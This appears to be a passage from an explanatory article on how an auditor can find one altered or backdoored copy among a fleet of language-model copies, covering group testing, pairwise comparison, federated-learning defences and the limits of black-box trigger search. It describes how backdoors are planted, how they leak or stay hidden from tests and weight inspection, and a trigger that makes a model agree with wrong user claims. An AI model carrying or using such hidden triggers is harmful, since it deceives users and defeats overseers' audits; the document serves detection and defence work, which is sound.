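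The second stage needs new answers. The 50 unaltered copies reached it because their first answers were unusual by chance, and counting those answers again would bias the second stage against them. Using new probes as well is better, because a copy may respond unusually to one border input for a harmless reason that would also affect its later answers to that input.

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence has used a similar procedure, according to Malloy and Nowak. Astronomers measure the radio energy from a star at a given frequency up to five times and move on as soon as one measurement falls below a threshold. Only a signal that meets the threshold all five times goes to a human operator. An auditor could likewise reserve the most expensive checks, such as taking a machine out of service and examining its weights, for the few copies that fail the second test.

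A copy that fails both tests differs from the others, but not necessarily because someone tampered with it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one of the faults in the 2025 Claude incident sent some requests to the wrong servers. An audit of answers could have found the affected requests without showing whether anyone had interfered.

### When the fleet is a poor standard

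Comparing copies with each other identifies the altered ones only if most copies are sound. Suppose someone has altered 600 of the 1,000 copies in the same way. The answers fall into two groups, and the data fit "600 altered, 400 sound" as well as "400 altered, 600 sound". Li and colleagues rule out the first explanation by assuming that outliers make up less than half of the sequences. When the number of outliers is unknown, Zhu and Zhou's method divides the sequences into two clusters and labels the smaller one as the outliers. In this fleet, it would name the 400 sound copies, and collecting more answers would make that wrong result more stable.

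One trusted copy is enough to tell which group is unaltered. A trustworthy record of the border input also helps. If the auditor knows that an unaltered copy returns both tokens on that input, and 600 copies each return only one, those 600 are suspect whether or not they are the majority. The search that drops copies once they have shown both tokens therefore does not need most copies to be unaltered, as long as the record came from an unaltered copy.

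The comparison also fails if all the copies share the alteration, as they apparently did in the Grok incidents. A partial rollout is easier to find. If 30 copies have received the change, they still form a minority, but an auditor who stops after finding the first would miss the other 29.

Even unaltered copies may not share a single output distribution. Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ (2025). If 100 of the 1,000 copies ran on a platform where the border input always produced the same token, the auditor would have 100 false suspects and one real one. Comparing each copy only with others on the same platform would avoid this, but a platform with only one or two copies has no majority to compare them with.

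The search also assumes that the auditor can choose which copy answers. If a shared address sends each query to a random copy, and the altered copy always returns the first token, that token appears 50.05% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting that shift with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power takes about 11 million queries, compared with about 3,000 for the search with separate addresses. Even then, the auditor would not know which copy to remove.

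Some services fall between these two situations because they keep a user's session on the same servers. Kellogg (2025) notes in *Anthropic full postmortem* that Claude's routing was "sticky", so a session that reached the wrong servers tended to stay there. If each new session reached one random copy and stayed with it, the auditor could open a session, repeat the query until both tokens appeared, and then start another. Reaching the altered copy with 95% probability would take about 3,000 sessions and 9,000 queries, three times as many queries as working through a list of addresses, because many sessions would reach copies the auditor had already cleared. The auditor would know which session reached the altered copy, but would need the operator's routing logs to find the machine.

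## Testing copies in pools

Even the adaptive search in the previous section has to query nearly every copy in the fleet. Group testing, which looks for a few defective items by testing pools of items together, can require far fewer tests. With blood samples, ten tests can find one defective sample among 1,000. Similar savings are possible for copies of a model only if an auditor can build a pool of them.

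### Dorfman's blood tests

In the 1940s, the US Army screened conscripts for syphilis with a blood test. The disease was rare, so almost every test came back negative and gave the Army very little information. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) traces pooled testing to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 that laboratories mix blood from many soldiers and test the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. After a positive result, the laboratory tests each member separately.

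If d of N people are infected, Dorfman's scheme works best with about √(Nd) pools and then needs at most about 2√(Nd) tests. To find one infected person among 1,000, a laboratory would make 32 pools of up to 32 people and run at most 64 tests. The scheme was the most common form of pooling in the Covid-19 pandemic. The University of Cambridge, for example, pooled samples from students' social groups of about eight.

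A simple counting argument shows how far anyone could improve on 64. T tests with yes-or-no results can produce 2ᵀ different sets of results. There are C(N, d) ways to choose d defective items from N, and each choice has to lead to a different set of results. Therefore

T ≥ log₂ C(N, d)

Nine yes-or-no tests can produce only 2⁹ = 512 different results, too few to identify one altered copy among 1,000. Ten tests can produce 1,024, which may be enough. Three altered copies among 1,000 could be any of 166,167,000 sets, so identifying them takes at least 28 tests. Accepting some risk of error does not reduce these numbers much. With T tests, the probability of identifying all d altered copies among N is at most 2ᵀ/C(N, d), so nine tests find one altered copy in 1,000 at most 51.2% of the time.

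### Halving the pool

Binary splitting reaches the limit of ten tests for a single defective item:

1. Test a pool of all the items. If the result is negative, stop.
2. Otherwise, test half of the pool.
3. If that half is positive, keep it. If it is negative, keep the other half, which must contain a defective item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one item is left.

If the auditor already knows that one item is defective, step 1 is unnecessary. Ten tests then narrow the pool from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. To find several defective items, the auditor removes each one after finding it and starts again. Finding three defective items among 1,000 this way takes at most 34 tests, compared with the minimum of 28. Dividing the items into d groups before halving comes closer to the minimum when N and d are large.

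Pooling works because defective items are rare. Aldridge and colleagues cite a result showing that if more than about 37% of items are defective, no procedure that guarantees the right answer can beat testing every item separately.

### Choosing all the pools in advance

Binary splitting is slow if each test takes hours, because every pool depends on the previous result. A non-adaptive design fixes all the pools beforehand, so the tests can run at the same time. *An introduction to group testing* (Johnson, 2023) illustrates this with seven plates of snacks, one of them poisoned, and three students who each eat from four plates. A different combination of students eats from each plate, so the combination that falls asleep identifies the poisoned one.

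The same method works for 1,000 items. The tester numbers them from 1 to 1,000, writes each number with ten binary digits, and makes one pool per digit, containing the items that have a 1 in that position. Reading each positive result as 1 and each negative result as 0 gives the number of the defective item. If two items are defective, the results can give the number of a third item that isn't. For example, if items 3 (011) and 5 (101) are defective, only the last three pools test positive, the same result as if item 7 (111) were the only defective one.

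Designs for several defective items use overlapping pools, often random ones, and a decoder that works out which items are defective. COMP, short for combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit, clears every item that appears in a negative pool and reports all the others. DD, short for definite defectives, begins in the same way but reports an item only if some positive pool contains no other uncleared item. Johnson's worked example has seven items and five pools:

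| Pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ● | | ● | | | ● | | Negative |
| B | ● | ● | | ● | | | ● | Positive |
| C | ● | | | | ● | | | Negative |
| D | | ● | ● | | ● | ● | | Positive |
| E | ● | | ● | ● | | ● | | Positive |

Pool A clears items 1, 3 and 6, and pool C clears item 5. COMP reports the remaining items, 2, 4 and 7. Item 2 is the only uncleared item in pool D and item 4 is the only one in pool E, so both must be defective, and DD reports them. Item 7 appears only in pool B, where items 2 and 4 already explain the positive result, so DD does not report it. If the tests make no errors, COMP reports every defective item and DD reports only defective ones.

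Suppose three of 1,000 items are defective and the tester puts each item into each pool with probability 1/4. The chance that a given pool contains a particular sound item and tests negative is 1/4 × (3/4)³, or about 10.5%. After 104 pools, the expected number of sound items COMP has not cleared is below 0.01. Those 104 tests are nearly four times the minimum of 28, but only about a tenth of the 1,000 needed to test each item separately.

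### Tests that make mistakes

Suppose each result is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the others. A test then provides at most 1 − h(ρ) bits of information instead of one, where

h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Dividing the counting bound by 1 − h(ρ) gives the approximate minimum number of tests for one defective item in 1,000:

| Share of results that are wrong | Minimum number of tests |
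|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 11% | 20 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 40% | about 340 |

Simple procedures need more tests when results can be wrong. If each test has a 5% chance of error, ten rounds of halving the pool succeed only 60% of the time, because all ten results have to be right. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises the success rate to about 99%, but takes 50 tests.

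COMP is especially vulnerable to false negatives, because a single negative pool clears every item in it. In the design with 104 pools, each defective item is in about 26 of them. If a pool containing a defective item tests negative 5% of the time, COMP has about a 73% chance of wrongly clearing any given defective item. A noise-tolerant version reports an item as defective if a large enough share of its pools test positive.

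### Why ten queries cannot search 1,000 copies

An auditor who hears that ten tests are enough may hope to find the altered copy with about ten queries. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- One test can cover many copies.
- A test is positive exactly when its pool contains an altered copy.
- The result is reliable.
- The auditor pays for each test, and running the models costs nothing extra.

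Blood testing comes close to meeting all four, but Dorfman's scheme still requires someone to draw blood from every soldier, so it reduces only the laboratory work. With language models, running a copy on a probe corresponds to drawing the blood, and it takes much more compute than comparing the answers afterwards.

Querying copies separately does not pool them. If an auditor queries ten of 1,000 copies once each, the answers contain no information about the other 990, however the auditor combines them. The record would be the same if any one of those 990 were the altered copy, so the auditor cannot clear them.

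If each of N copies is equally likely to be the altered one, an auditor who queries m of them has an m/N chance of reaching it, even with perfect probes. Guessing among the rest adds 1/N, so an auditor who queries ten of 1,000 copies has a 1.1% chance of identifying the altered one. To succeed 99% of the time, the auditor has to be prepared to query 989 of the 1,000.

The counting bound still holds, but it only gives the minimum number of tests. Reaching that minimum requires each test to cover about half of the copies, whereas an ordinary query covers only one.

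Pooling inputs is easier than pooling copies. For example, an auditor can put several candidate triggers into one prompt and test them all in a single model run. Aldridge and colleagues describe how Liang and Zou used a similar method to find objects in images, blending up to 16 images before passing them through a neural network.

### A shared address as a pool

An operator could create something like a pool by putting k copies behind one address and sending each query to one of them at random. If the auditor can choose the k copies, binary splitting is at least possible.

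Suppose first that only the altered copy gives a certain telltale answer, and that it does so with probability q. A query to the shared address reaches the altered copy with probability 1/k, so the telltale answer appears with probability q/k. The auditor therefore needs about 3k/q queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing the k copies one at a time takes about 3/q queries each, or 3k/q in total, so pooling saves no queries.

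For a small statistical shift, the pool makes matters much worse. Suppose unaltered copies answer "yes" with probability p and the altered copy with probability p + Δ. At the shared address, the probability is p + Δ/k. After n answers, the observed share of "yes" has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To make the shift z standard errors wide, the auditor needs

n = z² p(1 − p) k²/Δ²

The number of queries needed to detect the shift grows with the square of the pool size k, because pooling divides the shift by k but barely changes the randomness of each answer. The table shows roughly how many queries give a 95% chance of detecting one altered copy among k. The figures are for a telltale answer with q = 1% and a shift from 50% to 60%, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each test of the shift.

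| Copies, k | Telltale answer, shared address | Telltale answer, one copy at a time | Shift, shared address | Shift, one copy at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 265 | 265 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 27,000 | 2,650 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 2.7 million | 26,500 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 270 million | 265,000 |

A fleet requires a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Lowering the rate to that level would roughly triple the numbers in the last column, but once k reaches ten, they would still be far smaller than the numbers for the shared address.

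Binary splitting can take as many queries as checking every copy once, even for a telltale answer, because its ten successive pools (500, 250, 125 and so on) contain about 1,000 copies in total. For a small shift, it takes far more.

### Averages and majority votes

A system could also run all k copies on the same prompt, average their token probabilities, and draw the next token from the average. Every copy contributes to every answer, so one test covers the whole pool. But the averaged probability of "yes" is again p + Δ/k, the same as at the shared address. The auditor therefore needs the same number of one-token answers, and each takes k model runs instead of one. With ten copies and the shift from 50% to 60%, that means 27,000 answers and 270,000 model runs, compared with 2,650 runs for testing the copies separately.

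An auditor who could read the averaged probability directly would do better, although this goes beyond output-only access. Suppose harmless variation gives each copy's probability a standard deviation of σ, independently of the other copies. The alteration moves the average by Δ/k, and the noise in the average is σ/√k. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

(Δ/k) / (σ/√k) = Δ/(σ√k)

If the alteration moves the probability by 0.10 and σ is 0.001, a pool of 250 copies has a ratio of 6.3, so one reading would reveal the altered copy's presence. If the alteration moves it by only 0.01, the ratio falls below 6 in a pool of three copies. Averaging could thus save readings when the alteration is large, but large alterations are already the easiest to detect. Each reading of the 250-copy pool would still require 250 model runs.

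Dilution also matters in medicine, where a large volume of healthy blood can make an infected sample undetectable. Much of the theory of noisy group testing ignores dilution by assuming that the result depends on how many defective items are in the pool, but not on how many sound ones. Aldridge and colleagues call this the "only defects matter" property. They cite examples by Furon in which it fails and the number of tests grows faster than any fixed multiple of the counting bound. An auditor who averages outputs therefore cannot assume that the theory's estimates apply.

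A majority vote can hide a lone altered copy. If three or more copies answer a question and all the unaltered ones agree, the altered copy is always outvoted, so the test is never positive, however often it is repeated. Systems that use voting to make answers more reliable would therefore make a single altered copy harder to detect from outside.

The exception is a border input on which each unaltered copy is equally likely to choose either of two tokens. If a pool has 100 such copies and one altered copy that always chooses the first token, that token wins about 54% of the pool's votes instead of 50%. Detecting this difference with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 1,700 pool votes, or more than 170,000 model runs, because each vote runs all 101 copies. Querying the copies separately on the same input would take a few hundred queries.

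### Checking that all answers match

One kind of pooled test works on copies of a model if batch-invariant kernels and matching machines make all unaltered copies return identical text. A program can collect a group's replies to the same probe and report only whether they all match the reference's reply. A single differing reply makes the result positive no matter how large the group is, so pooling does not dilute the signal. The test still misses an altered copy whose reply to that probe is unchanged.

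System administrators solve a similar problem when they look for changed files. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data change. Aldridge and colleagues describe methods in which an administrator stores one hash for each of several overlapping sets of files. If a few files change later, the administrator can identify them from the pattern of changed hashes.

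An operator could pool replies in the same way. For each of the ten pools based on binary numbers, the operator would calculate a single hash from all the copies' replies and compare it with the expected value. The pattern of matches and mismatches would give the altered copy's number in binary. The auditor would receive ten hashes instead of 1,000.

This meets every premise except the one about cost. All 1,000 copies still have to run the probe, so the method saves comparisons and communication but no model runs. Those savings are small. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so separate hashes for 1,000 replies take only 32 kilobytes, and a computer can compare them almost instantly. Separate hashes also work for any number of altered copies. Pooling them would make sense only if sending each result took substantial resources, or if the auditor were not allowed to see results from individual copies.

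### Real pools in federated learning

Privacy rules create this situation in federated learning, where several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each organisation, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends the updated model to a central server, which combines the clients' updates. Because an update can reveal a client's data, some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. Hiding individual updates also makes it hard to notice a client that has deliberately trained on false data.

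Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, use group testing to find such clients. In their main experiments, 15 clients form eight overlapping groups of four, and the method has five steps:

1. The server obtains the combined model of each group through secure aggregation.
2. It measures how well each combined model performs on 100 validation examples, and summarises the weights of the model's last layer as a single number.
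3. It sorts the groups into clusters by these two values. Groups in the cluster with the best average performance test negative, and all other groups test positive.
4. A decoder estimates from the eight results how likely each client is to be malicious, on the assumption that 5% of the results are wrong.
5. The server removes the clients that the decoder flags, and training continues with the others.

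The researchers tried two rules for step 4. One flags every client whose score crosses a threshold. The other estimates the number of malicious clients and then flags that many, starting with the most suspicious.

In one attack, malicious clients relabelled pictures of horses as deer in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In another, they relabelled melanomas as harmless moles in ISIC2019, a collection of skin images. The table shows the results when five of the 15 clients were malicious. Attack success is the share of horses or melanomas that the final model misclassified as the attackers wanted. Robust federated aggregation (RFA) is an earlier defence that reduces the influence of unusual updates without identifying the malicious clients.

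| Defence | Attack success, horses | Accuracy, photographs | Attack success, melanomas | Balanced accuracy, skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| RFA | 25.2% | 79.7% | 38.5% | 61.7% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6% | 79.5% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% | 17.7% | 54.9% |
| Removing exactly the malicious clients | 3.7% | 80.5% | 20.0% | 61.0% |

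The threshold rule nearly eliminated the attack on the photographs, but it also removed honest clients, which lowered accuracy. The loss of accuracy was greater for the skin images, where clients' data differed widely. An honest client with unusual data can make its group perform badly, and about 20% of the group tests on the skin images gave the wrong result, compared with 9% for the photographs. A fleet auditor would have a similar problem with unaltered copies on unusual hardware.

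FedGT had a smaller advantage against an attack that shifted every label by one class. With five malicious clients, accuracy on the photographs was 49.1% without a defence, 76.8% with the threshold rule and 78.5% with RFA. The researchers also tested 30 clients, six of them malicious, in 12 groups of six. Against relabelling, the threshold rule came close to removing all the malicious clients and no others.

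The method fails if every group contains a malicious client, because all the tests are then positive and the decoder flags every client. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose the groups so that, with five malicious clients out of 15 and error-free tests, this would happen at most 20% of the time.

FedGT reduces the number of tests from 15 to eight, but it increases the amount of communication. Eight groups of four require 32 uploads from clients, whereas testing the 15 clients separately would take 15. The extra uploads protect privacy, because the server only sees combinations of at least four clients' models. The operator of a fleet can usually see each copy's answers, so it has no reason to accept the extra communication.

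Distributed computing, where many machines each do part of a large calculation, may be a closer parallel to the fleet. Aldridge and colleagues mention work by Jain, Cardone and Mohajer that uses group testing to identify machines returning deliberately false results.

Bu, Isakov and Kinsy describe another real pool in *A Secure and Robust Scheme for Sharing Confidential Information in IoT Systems* (2019). Their system splits a secret, such as an encryption key, into shares held by n devices, any t of which can reconstruct it. The system checks the reconstructed secret with an authentication code, and the check fails if any of the t devices supplied a false share. A single check therefore tests t devices reliably and without dilution.

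Even so, the method needs far more than a logarithmic number of tests. Testing every possible group would take C(n, t) tests, which is 15,504 for 20 devices and groups of five. The adaptive version tests groups until one passes, then replaces one member of that group with each of the other devices in turn. These replacements take n − t tests, or 15 in the example, and amount to testing the devices one by one. Bu and colleagues designed the method for attacks on at least a third of the devices, where pooling has little advantage anyway.

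### Tracing leaked copies

Group testing is mathematically similar to tracing pirated films and other content. A distributor gives each customer a copy with a different hidden watermark. Several customers may then combine their copies into a pirate version whose watermark matches different customers' watermarks in different places. The distributor has to work out which customers took part.

Laarhoven (2014), in *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing*, describes both problems with one model. Customers correspond to items, pirates to defective items, and each segment of the watermark to a test. A customer whose copy has a 1 in a segment belongs to that segment's pool. The symbol in that segment of the pirate version is the test result.

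Group testing and tracing differ in who controls the results. In group testing, the tester knows how defective items affect a test. In tracing, the pirates can fill each segment with any symbol that at least one of them has. For c pirates among n customers, Laarhoven gives a watermark length of about 2c² ln n segments when the pirates' strategy is unknown, compared with about c log₂ n tests in standard group testing. These formulas describe large groups, but for three pirates or defective items among 1,000, they would give 124 segments and 30 tests.

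If several altered copies can coordinate their answers and influence a pool's result, the auditor can no longer treat errors as random noise. The number of tests needed may then grow with the square of the number of altered copies instead of in proportion to it.

### Comparing copies in pairs

The counterfeit-coin problem also seems to take very few tests. One coin among N has a different weight, and the solver has only a balance. Each weighing has three possible results, so w weighings can distinguish at most 3ʷ cases. If the solver knows that the fake is heavier, 1,000 coins take seven weighings, because 3⁶ is 729 and 3⁷ is 2,187. If the fake may be heavier or lighter, w weighings are enough to find it among up to (3ʷ − 3)/2 coins and determine whether it is heavier or lighter. That limit is 1,092 coins for seven weighings, so seven are still enough.

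These low numbers are possible because a balance adds up the weights of hundreds of coins at once. Comparing the replies of two copies is like using a balance that holds only one coin on each side. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 copies is altered, and a probe makes its reply differ from the identical replies of all the others. If the auditor compares the copies in pairs, the worst case is that the first 499 pairs match. The altered copy is then in the last pair, and the auditor can identify it by comparing one member of that pair with a cleared copy. This takes 500 comparisons and requires 999 copies to run the probe. Fewer comparisons can't guarantee finding the altered copy, because they would leave at least two copies uncompared.

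If the auditor has to choose all the comparisons in advance, they can divide the copies into groups of three and compare one copy in each group with the other two. If both comparisons show a mismatch, the copy they share is altered. If only one does, the other copy in that comparison is altered. Separate pairs are not enough, because a mismatch does not show which of the two copies is altered. For 1,000 copies, with one group of four, this method takes 667 comparisons.

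Computer engineers study the general version of this problem under the name system diagnosis. Machines do the same job, and the engineers try to identify the faulty ones from a chosen set of comparisons. In the worst case, faulty machines may match or contradict each other in any way. If up to d of N machines may be faulty, two conditions are then necessary:

- N must be at least 2d + 1, because otherwise the faulty machines could form a group as large as the sound one and agree among themselves.
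- If the engineers choose the comparisons in advance, they must compare each machine with at least d others. Suppose a machine has only d − 1 partners and disagrees with all of them. Either the partners alone are faulty or the machine is faulty too, and the results can be the same in both cases.

At least Nd/2 comparisons are therefore needed, which is 1,500 for a fleet of 1,000 with up to three altered copies. A trusted reference reduces this to 1,000, one for each copy.

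Pairwise comparison requires more answers when unaltered copies vary in their responses, because the auditor then has to compare two samples that both contain random noise. For the probe with "yes" rates of 50% and 60%, an auditor who knows the normal rate exactly needs about 265 answers from a copy. An auditor who can only compare one copy with another needs about twice as many from each.

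## Backdoors that stay silent until a trigger appears

Adaptive searches, pools and pairwise comparisons all need a probe that the altered copy answers differently from the others. If the alteration is a backdoor, how hard it is to find one depends mainly on whether the backdoor affects the copy's answers at all when the trigger is absent. It does in case B but not in case C, where the auditor has to find the trigger.

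### Traces on ordinary inputs

Some backdoors leak, meaning the hidden behaviour sometimes appears without the trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) measured leakage in versions of the language model Qwen3-8B that had the same planted behaviour but different trigger phrases. With the cleanest phrases, the behaviour appeared on 94–95% of inputs that contained the trigger and on 0–18% of inputs that did not. Weaker triggers leaked heavily. If a copy leaks on 18% of ordinary prompts, 16 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

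Other backdoors change a model's behavior without the trigger too little for users to notice. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A backdoored version does the same unless the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, when it agrees with the user instead. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, and a tester would have to guess the phrase to see the changed behavior.

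Two copies can be equally accurate, however, and still assign different probabilities to their answers. Bai and colleagues, for example, caught nearly all backdoored copies with optimised prompts that contained no trigger. A backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged and that users never notice may therefore be case B rather than case C for an auditor with sensitive probes.

An attacker can tie the behaviour more closely to the trigger by adding clean examples to the poisoned training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor on its own, yet create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone do not show which feature of the input should set off the behaviour, and the clean ones make it clear. Adding clean data may not hide the fact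 that a copy was trained further, though, because the probes of Bai and colleagues also reacted to copies trained only on harmless examples.

### How many prompts it takes to hit the trigger

Suppose that in case C the auditor draws prompts at random from a source in which a share ε contain the trigger. The probability that none of m prompts contains it is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−mε). To keep the probability of missing the trigger below η, the auditor therefore needs about

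m = ln(1/η)/ε

prompts. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives this result and notes that the first trigger appears after 1/ε prompts on average.

| Trigger rate ε | Average prompts until the first trigger | Prompts per copy for 95% detection | Prompts for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| One in a million | 1 million | 3 million | 3 billion |
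| One in a billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 trillion |

At a trigger rate of one in a million, raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% increases the number of prompts needed per copy from 3 million to 4.6 million. These figures apply when a triggered answer always looks different. If it looks different only half the time, both prompt counts double.

In case C, choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help the auditor. Until a prompt contains the trigger, the auditor learns only that the prompts tried so far don't contain it. Srivastava proves that if the trigger's location is random, each new prompt hits it with probability ε, however the auditor chooses the prompt. The probability that at least one of m prompts hits it is therefore at most mε, so if ε is one in a million, a 95% chance of detection takes at least 950,000 prompts.

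An auditor can get close to the minimum number of prompts by not repeating any. If the trigger is one of a million equally likely phrases, testing 950,000 different phrases gives a 95% chance of finding it. That is about a third of the 3 million prompts needed when they are chosen at random and can repeat.

Attackers don't choose triggers at random, so an auditor who can guess what kind of trigger they would want may do much better. The value of ε depends heavily on where the prompts come from. One of the cleanest triggers in the Qwen3-8B experiment was "Answer Choices: (A)", which an auditor might hit almost at once with multiple-choice questions but might never hit with prompts from casual conversations.

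The trigger rate can also be much higher in use than in testing. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers rarely test in snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose a share δ of real requests contain the trigger, and a triggered answer does L more harm than an ordinary one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the average harm based on m random test prompts has a worst-case expected error of at least

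(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If half of real requests contain the trigger, L is 1 and ε is one in a million, the error is still at least about 0.125 after 1,000 test prompts. The true average harm is 0.5 if the model has the backdoor and 0 if it does not.

### Why comparing copies does not lower the number

An auditor could send each prompt to all 1,000 copies and look for an answer that stands out. This makes a triggered answer easier to recognise, because the other 999 copies show what a normal answer looks like, but it doesn't make the trigger more likely to appear. On a prompt without the trigger, all 1,000 copies have the same output distribution, so their answers contain no information about which copy is altered. At a trigger rate of one in a million, the altered copy still has to receive about 3 million prompts, and because the auditor doesn't know which copy is altered, every copy has to receive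 that many.

Dividing the prompts among the copies doesn't work either. If the auditor sends 3,000 different prompts to each copy, for a total of 3 million, a few of them probably contain the trigger. But the chance that the altered copy receives one of those few is only about 0.3%, and the trigger has no effect on unaltered copies. The auditor also can't drop copies early, as in the search with a border input, because a normal answer doesn't show that a copy is unaltered.

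Harmless variation would also produce many odd answers among 3 billion. The auditor can check each one by resending its prompt to the same copy. If the prompt contained the trigger, the odd behaviour should return, whereas a chance variation usually won't.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A cleverly chosen trigger can be even harder to find than a random one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company can hide such a backdoor from any feasible amount of testing by the bank.

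A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter n, which sets how hard the cryptography is to break. Every efficient algorithm's detection rate may exceed its false-alarm rate only by an amount that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

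The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, including digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can efficiently produce a valid one. In the proof, a valid signature within the input acts as the trigger. The argument has four steps:

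1. On any input without a valid signature, the backdoored model gives the same answer as the original.
2. An auditor who sees the two models differ must therefore have sent an input with a valid signature.
3. The auditor does not have the secret key, so the auditor's algorithm must have forged that signature.
4. If the algorithm were efficient, it would break the signature scheme, which contradicts the assumption.

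The result still holds if the auditor can query both the original model and the backdoored one. A fleet auditor with a reference model has this access, and hundreds more unaltered copies would not help. Even someone who can read the backdoored model's weights cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original.

Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. But a fleet auditor would need only one such input, because sending it to all 1,000 copies would identify the altered one.

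The theorem rests on several premises, and some are easier to challenge than others:

- **The auditor's computing power is limited.** An auditor with unlimited time could try every possible signature, but this is not feasible in practice.
- **One-way functions exist.** Nobody has proved this. However, an auditor who relied on its being false would need to be able to break the signature scheme.
- **The input is longer than a signature.** A model that accepts only a few short values may have no room for one. Prompts for language models can run to thousands of words, so this hardly limits an attack on them.
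- **The auditor can only send queries.** Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the model itself may be able to work out that it contains a backdoor.
- **The backdoored model matches the original exactly on all other inputs.** This is the weakest premise for real attacks, because backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning need not meet it.

The triggers of fine-tuned backdoors are also much less exact than signatures, which stop working if a single character changes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference in backdoored language models, and that alternative trigger words not used in the original training also set off the behaviour. An inexact trigger is easier to hit by chance, and a near miss may give an adaptive auditor a hint.

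The theorem therefore rules out an output test that catches every possible backdoor, but tests may still catch most backdoors made by fine-tuning. An intruder who controls a server's software could more easily meet the theorem's premise of an exact match, because a separate program could check for the signature and leave the model untouched.

Srivastava proves a related result in which whoever controls the model's deployment creates the triggers. Every real request can then contain a trigger, while a random test prompt contains one with probability 2⁻ⁿ for inputs made of two n-bit parts. The result fails if the auditor can use the model's function for recognising triggers, because the auditor could then construct triggers too.

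### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

Later work has tried to hide backdoors in the weights as well. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that a 2024 extension of the theorem covers a class of language models. The extension relies on a cryptographic method for scrambling programs, and that method remains far from practical. Even the models without backdoors have to contain scrambled programs, so they do not resemble models in ordinary use.

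In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to some of the weights and covering it with random noise. They proved that detecting the pattern is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of recognising a faint signal in a few coordinates of noisy data. Researchers believe that problem is infeasible at the signal strength used. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered images, and three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

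But the proof compares the backdoored classifier with a noisy version of the original, not the original itself. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so a backdoored classifier must label at least 1.5% of them differently from the original. An auditor with a trusted copy of the original would have a 95% chance of seeing a difference within about 200 images.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some backdoors can stay hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights and unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

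- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Unlike the others, this backdoor lets the attacker change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could hide something the model should have noticed.

The theorem guarantees that a backdoored model looks like one that honest training could have produced. A fleet auditor can instead check whether a copy matches one particular original. The attack changes the random numbers in the first layer, so a backdoored copy would have different weights from the other 999, and probably different outputs on ordinary inputs. The result is more worrying if whoever trained the model planted the backdoor, because every copy would then have it.

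### Testing many candidate triggers in one prompt

If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, the auditor can search for it directly. Testing 50,000 candidate phrases one at a time takes 50,000 prompts per copy. With group testing, the auditor can pack 100 phrases into each prompt and use only 500 prompts. If one of those prompts sets off the backdoor, the auditor can isolate the trigger by halving that prompt's list of phrases about seven times.

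This takes 500,000 prompts for the fleet instead of 50 million, plus about seven more for the copy that reacted. The prompts are longer, so computation falls by less than the number of prompts does.

The calculation is illustrative, since no published experiment appears to have tested it on language models. It assumes that the trigger is on the list and still works when surrounded by 99 other phrases. The finding that a trigger's position matters little supports the second assumption, but a prompt full of unrelated phrases is more unusual than a normal request containing a trigger.

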